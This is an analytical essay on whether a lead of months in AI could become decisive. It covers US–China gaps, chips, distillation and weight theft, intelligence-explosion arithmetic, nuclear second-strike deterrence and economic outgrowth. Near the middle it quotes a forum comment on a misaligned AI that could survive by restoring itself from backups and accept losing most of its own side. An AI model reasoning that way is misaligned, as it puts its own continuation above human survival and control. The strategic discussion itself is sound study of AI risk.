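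However, OpenAI was often barely in front. Epoch counts any new top score as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, about a week's progress apart. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out that the steps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent. So the leading American companies have been close together since 2024, which fits OpenAI's explanation in 2025 that it was one of many AGI efforts.

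### How far behind is China?

Every model that has topped Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Epoch calculated that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months up to December 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI measured a related gap, between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May. For each day, the researchers found the most recent frontier model that the best open-weight model had plausibly matched. They counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the data, which favored the open-weight models. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. The average difference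 in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Government tests give similar results. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

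Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same two Chinese models on cyberattacks alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. The gap was larger in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was new. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. But long attacks that a model carries out by itself are closer to what a military planner would worry about.

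The latest estimate, from late November, is a gap of six to seven months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites this Epoch figure, which is based on Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

Other people think China has nearly caught up. In October Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). But the gap in scores doesn't measure how far behind China is in time. As Epoch's formula shows, scores flatten out as models approach 100%, so a small difference in scores near the top can correspond to a large difference in capability. Only three of the 15 highest-ranked models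 were Chinese.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that beat the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July at designing the parts of websites that users see. This is one narrow skill, but it shows that a country can be six months behind on average and still be ahead in a particular area. A rival that was behind at everything except automating AI research would be much more dangerous than you would expect from its average score.

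When the researcher Zilan Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, "How far ahead is far ahead?", none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

### Chips and the cost of safety rules

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap between models. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Google and Amazon also make their own chips, which adds to the American supply.

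China has more computing power than it produces. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States produces about 50 times as much computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much as China. Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others, and rent many more in foreign data centres, which American rules allow. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. By the end of 2027, American chips will probably supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power.

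Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the gap in 2025 to estimate how much safety rules would reduce the United States' advantage. He considered bills in California and New York that would make large developers publish safety policies and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that the tests would cost a developer about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delays and extra complexity would bring the total to about 1%, and he allowed another 1% for later rules. With the combined 2% cost, a country that could have trained a model 10 times as big as its rival's could train one about 9.8 times as big.

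At Alexander's rate of one to two years for a tenfold advantage, a 2% cost shortens the lead by only three to six days, if every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. He also thinks that selling advanced chips directly to China could cut the advantage to about twofold, which by the same conversion would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. His calculation applies only to rules that add little expense. A pause in research would shorten the lead by months, however many chips the United States had.

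### How followers catch up

China is closer behind than its chips alone would allow because followers learn from the leader.

The simplest way for rivals to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. Even an announcement helps, because rivals learn from it that an approach works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model and published the method, so everyone else could use it.

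People who change jobs take what they know with them. This matters most when they move between American companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, had all worked at OpenAI. Fewer researchers move to China than a few famous returnees suggest. Qian cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments.

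Distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, is probably more important. 80,000 Hours compares its estimated effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months.

It is hard to prove that a particular model is a copy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 only 19 days before GLM-5.2 came out, so Z.ai would have had to distill that model very quickly.

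Theft could close a gap faster than any of these. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a spy who copied the file would have the model without paying to train it. The thief would catch up with the leader but would still need enough chips to run the model and improve on it. Alexander points out that California's safety law makes developers report how they protect the weights of unreleased models, so this safety rule could help preserve an American lead.

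### Why the measured gaps could mislead

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI warns that the real gap may be larger because the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It was one of two models that produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. AISI found that Chinese models were four to seven months behind, but it compared them with models from before those jumps, and the finding doesn't predict how long Chinese models will take to match Mythos Preview. If a developer kept its best models to itself, they would also be harder to copy, and the gap could widen without outsiders noticing.

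Secrecy could hide Chinese progress too. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from releasing their best models openly. But Epoch has some evidence that public benchmarks overstate the ability of at least the open-weight models. These models tend to do less well on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, probably because their developers train them harder for the public ones.

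The seven-week figure may also be going out of date. Epoch's count stops in June 2026, and in September the blogger Alberto argued that OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. This is an opinion based on revenue, benchmark scores and OpenAI's work on a famous mathematical problem, but the revenue gap is real. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies need money to buy chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic pull away, they could still overtake each other every few weeks while everyone else falls further behind.

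The length of a lead also depends on whether the rival is a company or a country. A founder who wants to reach AGI before Google has to look at the gap between American companies, which has often been only weeks. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead this month matters little to an official who wants the United States to beat China, provided that the government could control whatever either company built. The American lead over China has never been large, but China has not overtaken the United States at any point in the period Epoch's comparison covers.

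China's position doesn't depend on any one company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. If DeepSeek fell behind, Moonshot or Z.ai could take its place, so an American company's lead over DeepSeek is not the same as its lead over China.

### The atomic bomb and other races

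Bostrom collected the dates of some earlier technology races in *Superintelligence*. The United States had the fission bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. The gap for the hydrogen bomb was about a year, from 1952 to 1953. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later. The United States led by about five years in missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target. The third and fourth countries usually took much longer. Britain tested a fission bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

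The gaps between the two superpowers ranged from a few months to five years, and most were longer than today's gaps in AI. Neither superpower gained control of the world through any of these leads. The evidence comes from a handful of races between two countries that could each spend enormous sums to catch up, so it doesn't show how long a less determined rival would take.

The American nuclear monopoly is the most interesting case because the weapon was so powerful. It lasted just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Some people wanted the United States to exploit it, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The American government proposed such control in 1946 without threatening war, and the Soviet Union refused. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened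 its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

The United States may have been able to take control of the world and chosen not to, or its advantage may never have been decisive. Bostrom lists reasons why human organisations might decline to use a decisive advantage, such as uncertainty, trouble coordinating, and not wanting ever more power. Wu takes the second view in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), and adds that a rival needs much less to avoid domination than a power needs to dominate.

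The second explanation seems right, at least for the early years. The United States had only about 9 bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later, and the Soviet Union had a very large army in the middle of Europe. The case is less clear by the end of 1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs. If the United States held back by choice, the example is not very reassuring, because another winner might behave differently.

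Publication and espionage, both familiar to AI developers, helped the Soviet Union catch up. The American government published a general account of the project within days of bombing Nagasaki, and spies supplied the bomb's design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The Americans also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949 their intelligence experts thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one the following month. A president deciding how much of a lead in AI to use for safety work would have to rely on similar estimates.

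This history counts against the simplest version of the winner argument, in which whoever gets ahead stays ahead and then takes over. GPT-4 led for almost a year, which gave OpenAI a large business but no power over other countries. But short leads don't refute the claim that a few months could be decisive at the right moment, such as during an intelligence explosion. If that claim is right, being ahead at that moment matters much more than being ahead earlier. The United States has a good chance of being ahead of China whenever that moment comes, if the pattern since 2023 holds. A company that joins the race to be first has no such assurance, because the lead among American companies could easily change hands again before then.

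## Could a lead of a few months become decisive?

A lead of a few months could become decisive if AI research speeds up enormously while one developer is ahead. The leader would also have to keep its discoveries to itself and use them before a rival catches up.

Suppose a rival is four months behind the leader on the same path when AI makes the leader's research run ten times faster. Over the next four months, the leader makes 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the rival only reaches the point where the leader sped up. The rival then speeds up too. It is still four months behind by the calendar, but the gap in progress is now 40 months at the old pace. At recent rates, that much progress would add about 47 points to the top score on Epoch AI's index, more than twice the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

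The wider gap lasts only as long as research stays fast. If the leader hits a limit and returns to the old pace, the rival has four more months of fast research, which shrinks the gap back to four months of research at the old pace.

A gap of 40 months is also much smaller than the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example. Research would have to run 60 to 90 times faster to turn a four-month lead into a gap that large, or 10 to 15 times faster with the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants.

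### Kokotajlo's argument and his retraction

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) that someone could gain such an advantage even without a sudden explosion. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He later improved the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He thought a 30-year lead in technology was plausibly enough to dominate everyone else during and after the Industrial Revolution. If change is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he saw a reasonable chance that one would last for a few years.

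In the same review, Kokotajlo explained that the argument fails because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared two rivals who keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the front car's acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, its lead in distance grows only slightly, and its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

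In the earlier example, suppose that nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas are public, so both sides speed up together. Four months of research at ten times the old speed yields 40 months' worth of progress, but at most four months' worth is exclusive to the leader. Adding the original four-month lead gives a gap of at most eight months at the old pace, which a rival working at the new pace could close in about 24 days.

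The 40-month gap therefore depends on the leader producing most of its progress itself and keeping it secret. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano found this plausible for a major country but not for a company. Christiano's position fits the arithmetic better, because a country with several leading laboratories produces a larger share of the world's progress than any one of them.

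### Would secrets be easier to keep?

Some of the ways followers now catch up would work less well once AI did the research. AI systems don't leave for better-paid jobs, and fewer people would understand the newest methods well enough to pass them on. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research. If a rival's engineers take three months to reconstruct a method, they are three months out of date today. If research ran ten times faster, they would miss as much progress in those three months as now takes 30 months.

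However, the rival would have its own AI, only a few months behind the leader's, and working from clues is usually easier than inventing from scratch. The rival could also keep distilling the leader's models as long as the leader sold access to them. If the leader stopped selling access, it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

Theft could do more damage than it does now, because if a model does the research, a spy who copies its weights gives the rival the leader's whole research staff. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived.

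Secrecy might also slow the leader down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which sharing improvements among organisations makes progress across the whole field feed on itself, even when no single organisation could achieve this alone. If every laboratory in such a field kept its ideas secret, the explosion that gave them a reason for secrecy might not happen.

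### The returns to research

How much AI research speeds up depends largely on its returns, meaning how much AI improves when research effort doubles. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what happens once AI does all the work of improving AI software. If an improvement halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, the developer can run twice as many on the same chips to look for the next improvement.

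Let m be the number of times that efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If m is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. In the simplest case, where twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, each doubling takes

2^(1/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for m, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

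If m is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 89% as long as the previous one. If the first takes three months, the first ten take about 19 months in total, and the tenth takes only one month. Suppose a rival starts four months after the leader. When the rival begins its first doubling, the leader's AI is about 2.6 times as efficient as the rival's. By the end of the leader's tenth doubling, it is about ten times as efficient.

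Other values in the range give very different results. If m is 3.6, the leader completes ten doublings in under eight months, and its AI is then more than 400 times as efficient as the rival's. If m is 0.4, the second doubling takes over eight months and the third takes two years. The leader's advantage is then down to about 8%. The same four-month lead could become overwhelming or nearly worthless, and the evidence on returns is too weak to determine which.

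Davidson and colleagues also describe two slower loops, in which AI improves and builds the chips.

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone would make progress accelerate | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training | Months to train a new model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US |
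| Chip technology | Designs better chips and chipmaking methods | Many months to produce enough of the new chips | About 65% | The US and allies that supply the chip industry |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | About 80% | Countries with a lot of industry, including China |

These are rough guesses that leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They still count against the winner argument, because the loops most likely to produce accelerating progress are also the slowest and spread power most widely. If an explosion needs new factories, a four-month lead is a small fraction of the time it takes to build one, and China might build them faster than the United States.

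A lead of months is most valuable in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits, which they equate to four jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But they find it fairly plausible that a software explosion would stall after a thousandfold gain. A rival a few months behind could then catch up while both sides waited for better chips.

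### How quickly can one AI build the next?

Models of an intelligence explosion often use an equation of the form

dA/dt = kAⁿ

where A is AI capability and k is a constant. If n is greater than 1, capability goes to infinity on a particular date. Nobody expects this literally, but it has encouraged the idea that the first to start an explosion would leave everyone else behind almost at once.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that the equation treats every improvement as if it took effect instantly. In practice, a developer has to design and train an AI system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can be built by any given date, and growth can't become vertical however much each generation improves on the last. He thinks such a minimum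 is very likely.

The generation time also determines how much a lead matters. Training a leading model takes about three months, so a four-month lead is little more than one generation. If the generation time fell to a week, the same lead would cover about 17 generations. Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff lasting hours or days very unlikely for similar reasons, so a lead of a few days would rarely matter.

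Ord expects growth in an intelligence explosion to accelerate at first as AI shortens the generation time, then settle at a high, constant rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some ceiling. A rival that stayed four months behind would fall further behind in capability while growth was accelerating, remain behind by a constant multiple while the growth rate was steady, and catch up as the leader approached the ceiling. The leader's best opportunity would therefore come in the middle of the explosion and then disappear.

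Ord still thinks self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. He also thinks a decade of progress every year would be dangerous even if the speed-up went no further.

### Chips, experiments and harder problems

The most familiar objection to an intelligence explosion is that ideas get harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Rendall and colleagues suggest that David Thorstad's 2025 paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* may be one of the two strongest replies to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns mean that handing research over to AI is not enough by itself to start an explosion, but one could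 still happen if the number of AIs doing research grew faster than the problems got harder.

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models. If a developer had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. Better researchers would run fewer useless experiments, but nobody has reliably measured how far good judgement can replace computing power.

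AI may speed up only some of the work of developing AI. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power that step needs, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts" that end when the step that AI hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck.

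Some improvements in algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so a developer needs more chips to benefit from them. If computing power is the main constraint, a rival that is four months behind but has many more chips could overtake the leader. This helps the United States against China, but it hurts a company that hopes to win with a slight lead over richer competitors.

### Has the loop started?

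AI is already speeding up AI research, but probably not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by asking how much more productive researchers become when AI improves by one point on Epoch's index. They estimate that both research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have roughly tripled each year, which implies an m of 1. They also estimate that making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. (With an m of 1.2, the threshold would be about 13%.)

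They estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compound gain of 9% for each of the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

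Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point over 16 points. The calculation also pairs a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the score of a different model.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point is probably rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

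Figures from the companies do suggest that AI is contributing more. According to Anthropic, its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Both companies have an interest in impressing investors, and none of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Lines of code are an especially poor measure, because AI makes it easy to write more code than anyone needs.

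The forecasts that Cunningham and colleagues cite disagree less than they seem to. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) would triple by 2029. Clark's forecast is compatible with either of these, because an AI might be able to build its successor without doing so any faster than people do.

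It will be hard to tell when AI progress starts to feed on itself. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, this can happen before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be very fast without it. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion, because returns may change later.

A result below the threshold should be only limited reassurance to a government worried about a rival, because a single tenfold speed-up that went no further would still turn a four-month lead into 40 months of progress at the old pace. The threshold matters more for the much larger gaps that Aschenbrenner describes.

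### What could the leader do in four months?

Forty months of research is worth less to a leader that has only four months to use it, because in an ordinary 40 months a country also builds factories, tests weapons and trains people to operate them. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. A new chip factory takes years to build. The leader might have designs for much better drones but still be fighting with the old ones when its rival obtains similar designs.

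The leader's AI might also have improved mostly at skills that matter less in a war. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is most likely in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Progress could be much slower in messier fields, including many that matter in a war. An AI could be 40 months ahead at improving algorithms but only a few months ahead at planning a campaign or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that an advanced narrow system could discover methods that improve AI more broadly. They also warn that in a self-sustaining acceleration, small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power.

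A four-month lead favours actions the leader can take with software and its existing equipment. It could attack computer networks, give its government better advice or try to influence people in the rival country. If it also disabled the rival's data centres, the rival's research would stop and the lead would grow beyond four months.

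## Could the leader dominate rivals that have nuclear weapons and economies of their own?

A country that led in AI could become much richer and better armed than its rivals without being able to dominate them, because a rival with nuclear weapons could still destroy the leader's cities. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison leaves this out. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, and the coalition might never have attacked if Iraq had had them. To dominate the world, the leader would have to disarm its nuclear rivals or gain control without fighting them. It might outgrow them economically, take the resources of space first, or get them to accept its authority.

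Opinions differ widely on whether any of this would work. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone has a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks AI won't let anyone conquer a well-armed nuclear power.

### What nuclear weapons prevent

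Fearon makes his case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the think tank RAND. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's population is 7% of the United States' and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it too dangerous to invade. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to deter an invasion.

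Fearon compares a war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

Nuclear deterrence protects a country's vital interests but not everything it wants. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed an American threat to start a nuclear war over it. They conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power elsewhere. Fearon likewise accepts that the first country to use AI well in battle might seize some territory, and mentions a Chinese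 attack on Taiwan. These would be serious losses, but the leader would gain a few years of military superiority, not rule over the Earth.

### Disarming a nuclear power

A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being hit. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss three ways an attacker could remove that ability. The attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the communications its leaders would use to order retaliation, or intercept the missiles it fires back.

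To destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, the attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic. The defender can make the search harder by using decoys, hiding launchers under netting, or moving them faster. These measures are cheap and don't require good AI.

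Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and also the hardest to assess. States keep several separate command systems, and an attacker can't test its methods on the real ones without risking war. The target might retaliate even if the attack worked. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system intended to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

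Missile defence is difficult mainly because attacking is cheaper than defending. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. A rival facing a perfect missile shield could deliver its weapons by other means, such as the long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is already developing.

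Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle with this problem, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand. Simulations would depend on assumptions that nobody could check, so the AI might be unable to estimate the attack's chance of success. Reliable control over other people's minds is the only capability he sees that would clearly defeat every countermeasure. He thinks that if we imagine such powers, there is no sensible policy left to discuss.

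The defender therefore has an easier task than the attacker, since it only has to create doubt. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much doubt it needs. Let π be the probability that a first strike completely disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack itself. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

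(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

If we ignore I, a leader who is 90% sure of success needs a prize worth at least a ninth of the damage from retaliation. At 50%, the prize must be worth at least as much as the damage. Few political aims are worth even a ninth of the harm of losing a country's major cities, so a 90% chance of success isn't enough to justify the attempt for ordinary purposes.

But a leader who believes that victory brings control of the lightcone might accept much worse odds, which weakens deterrence. Deterrence might also fail against a misaligned AI. A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that an AI could restore itself from backups and might not mind losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything.

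*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* itself doesn't apply the formula to AGI. It assumes that whoever builds an aligned AGI will dominate everyone else completely, so that no second strike is possible. That assumption needs an argument, and Fearon disputes it.

### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

The most detailed argument is in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Pimpale thinks nuclear deterrence has lasted because defeating it is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can outbuild the side building interceptors. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the side building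 interceptors would have the advantage.

This example requires costs to fall a hundredfold. In the same article, Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's, though a leader with a much larger economy could then win by spending more.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending at two American rocket companies Pimpale examines. If AI made all of that work free, costs would fall only two- to threefold. The rest would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects some savings there, because much of the price of a specialised component pays for design and testing.

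Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that AI could make about 100,000 orbital interceptors affordable. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 to reliably stop one North Korean missile, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. If both figures are right, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one place, or fewer if the missiles were of the faster modern kind. Missile defence could therefore work only if a first strike had already destroyed nearly all of the rival's missiles, which is how Pimpale intends it to be used.

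He estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, which makes it hard to argue that a lead of months would be decisive. If China stayed seven months behind, it would have the same tools for most of that time and could use them to build more missiles, better decoys and defences of its own. It might also try to sabotage the American project. Rivals can also strengthen their arsenals without waiting for better AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade and enlarge theirs because they see gaps in their deterrents.

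Rivals would probably notice such a build-up, since tens of thousands of new satellites are hard to hide. Pimpale thinks a leader might disguise its preparations as a civilian project, but a single spy could expose them, and the plan would require an actual nuclear attack. An open build-up might persuade a rival to give in without a war, but would give it years to respond.

Instead of attacking, a patient leader might use its wealth, propaganda and deniable cyberattacks to win one concession at a time, each too small to justify a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes this as possible but risky, because nobody can predict which demand will make a rival fight. It argues that nuclear weapons would mainly buy time, which helps only countries that have the AI to strengthen their deterrents. By this reasoning, China is probably safe, while Russia would gradually become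 obsolete. The post also argues that small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm, although Fearon cites North Korea as an example of how secure they are.

Fearon has the better argument about a lead of months, because much of what an attacker needs would take years to build and could fail in ways nobody can rule out beforehand. Pimpale's argument is more worrying if the lead lasts years, or if one country has advanced AI and its rival has none. Lalwani admits that a very fast takeoff could "really change the calculus", since countermeasures take time too.

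Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if such a strike were impossible. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state that feared one might be quicker to fire in a crisis. These fears are harder to settle with AI than they were with missiles, because AI capability can't be measured from satellite photographs the way missiles could be counted.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson of Forethought asks whether the leading country could instead come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

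It couldn't if growth stayed exponential. When every economy doubles every 30 years, roughly the recent pace, one that is eight times as large as another remains eight times as large, and nobody's share changes. But AGI could make growth speed up. A country could spend its output on more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output to spend. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

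Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so larger economies grow faster.

Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and everyone else, trading together, has 40%. The leader's share rises to 67% by the time its output has doubled, 86% when it has grown tenfold, and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold. The rest of the world still gets richer, but its share shrinks towards zero. In reality, growth would eventually hit physical limits and the others could catch up.

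The faster economies grow, the shorter the lead needed to dominate rivals economically. Suppose two economies follow the same growth path, one behind the other. The leader needs to be between six and seven doublings ahead to have 99% of their combined output. If output doubles once a year, that means a lead of more than six years. A four-month lead would be enough only if output doubled about every 18 days. Davidson thinks an economy at the limits of technology might double in weeks, but he expects that soon after AGI the stock of machines and factories will take about a year to double.

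Trade makes it harder for the leader to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow without trading, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it stops trading. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (This works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American to foreign output, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, a 73% share.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

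No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Even the United States would have to recreate decades of work by foreign suppliers before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might temporarily cut everybody's output to a third. He doesn't think this would stop a determined leader. The leader could separate gradually, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover.

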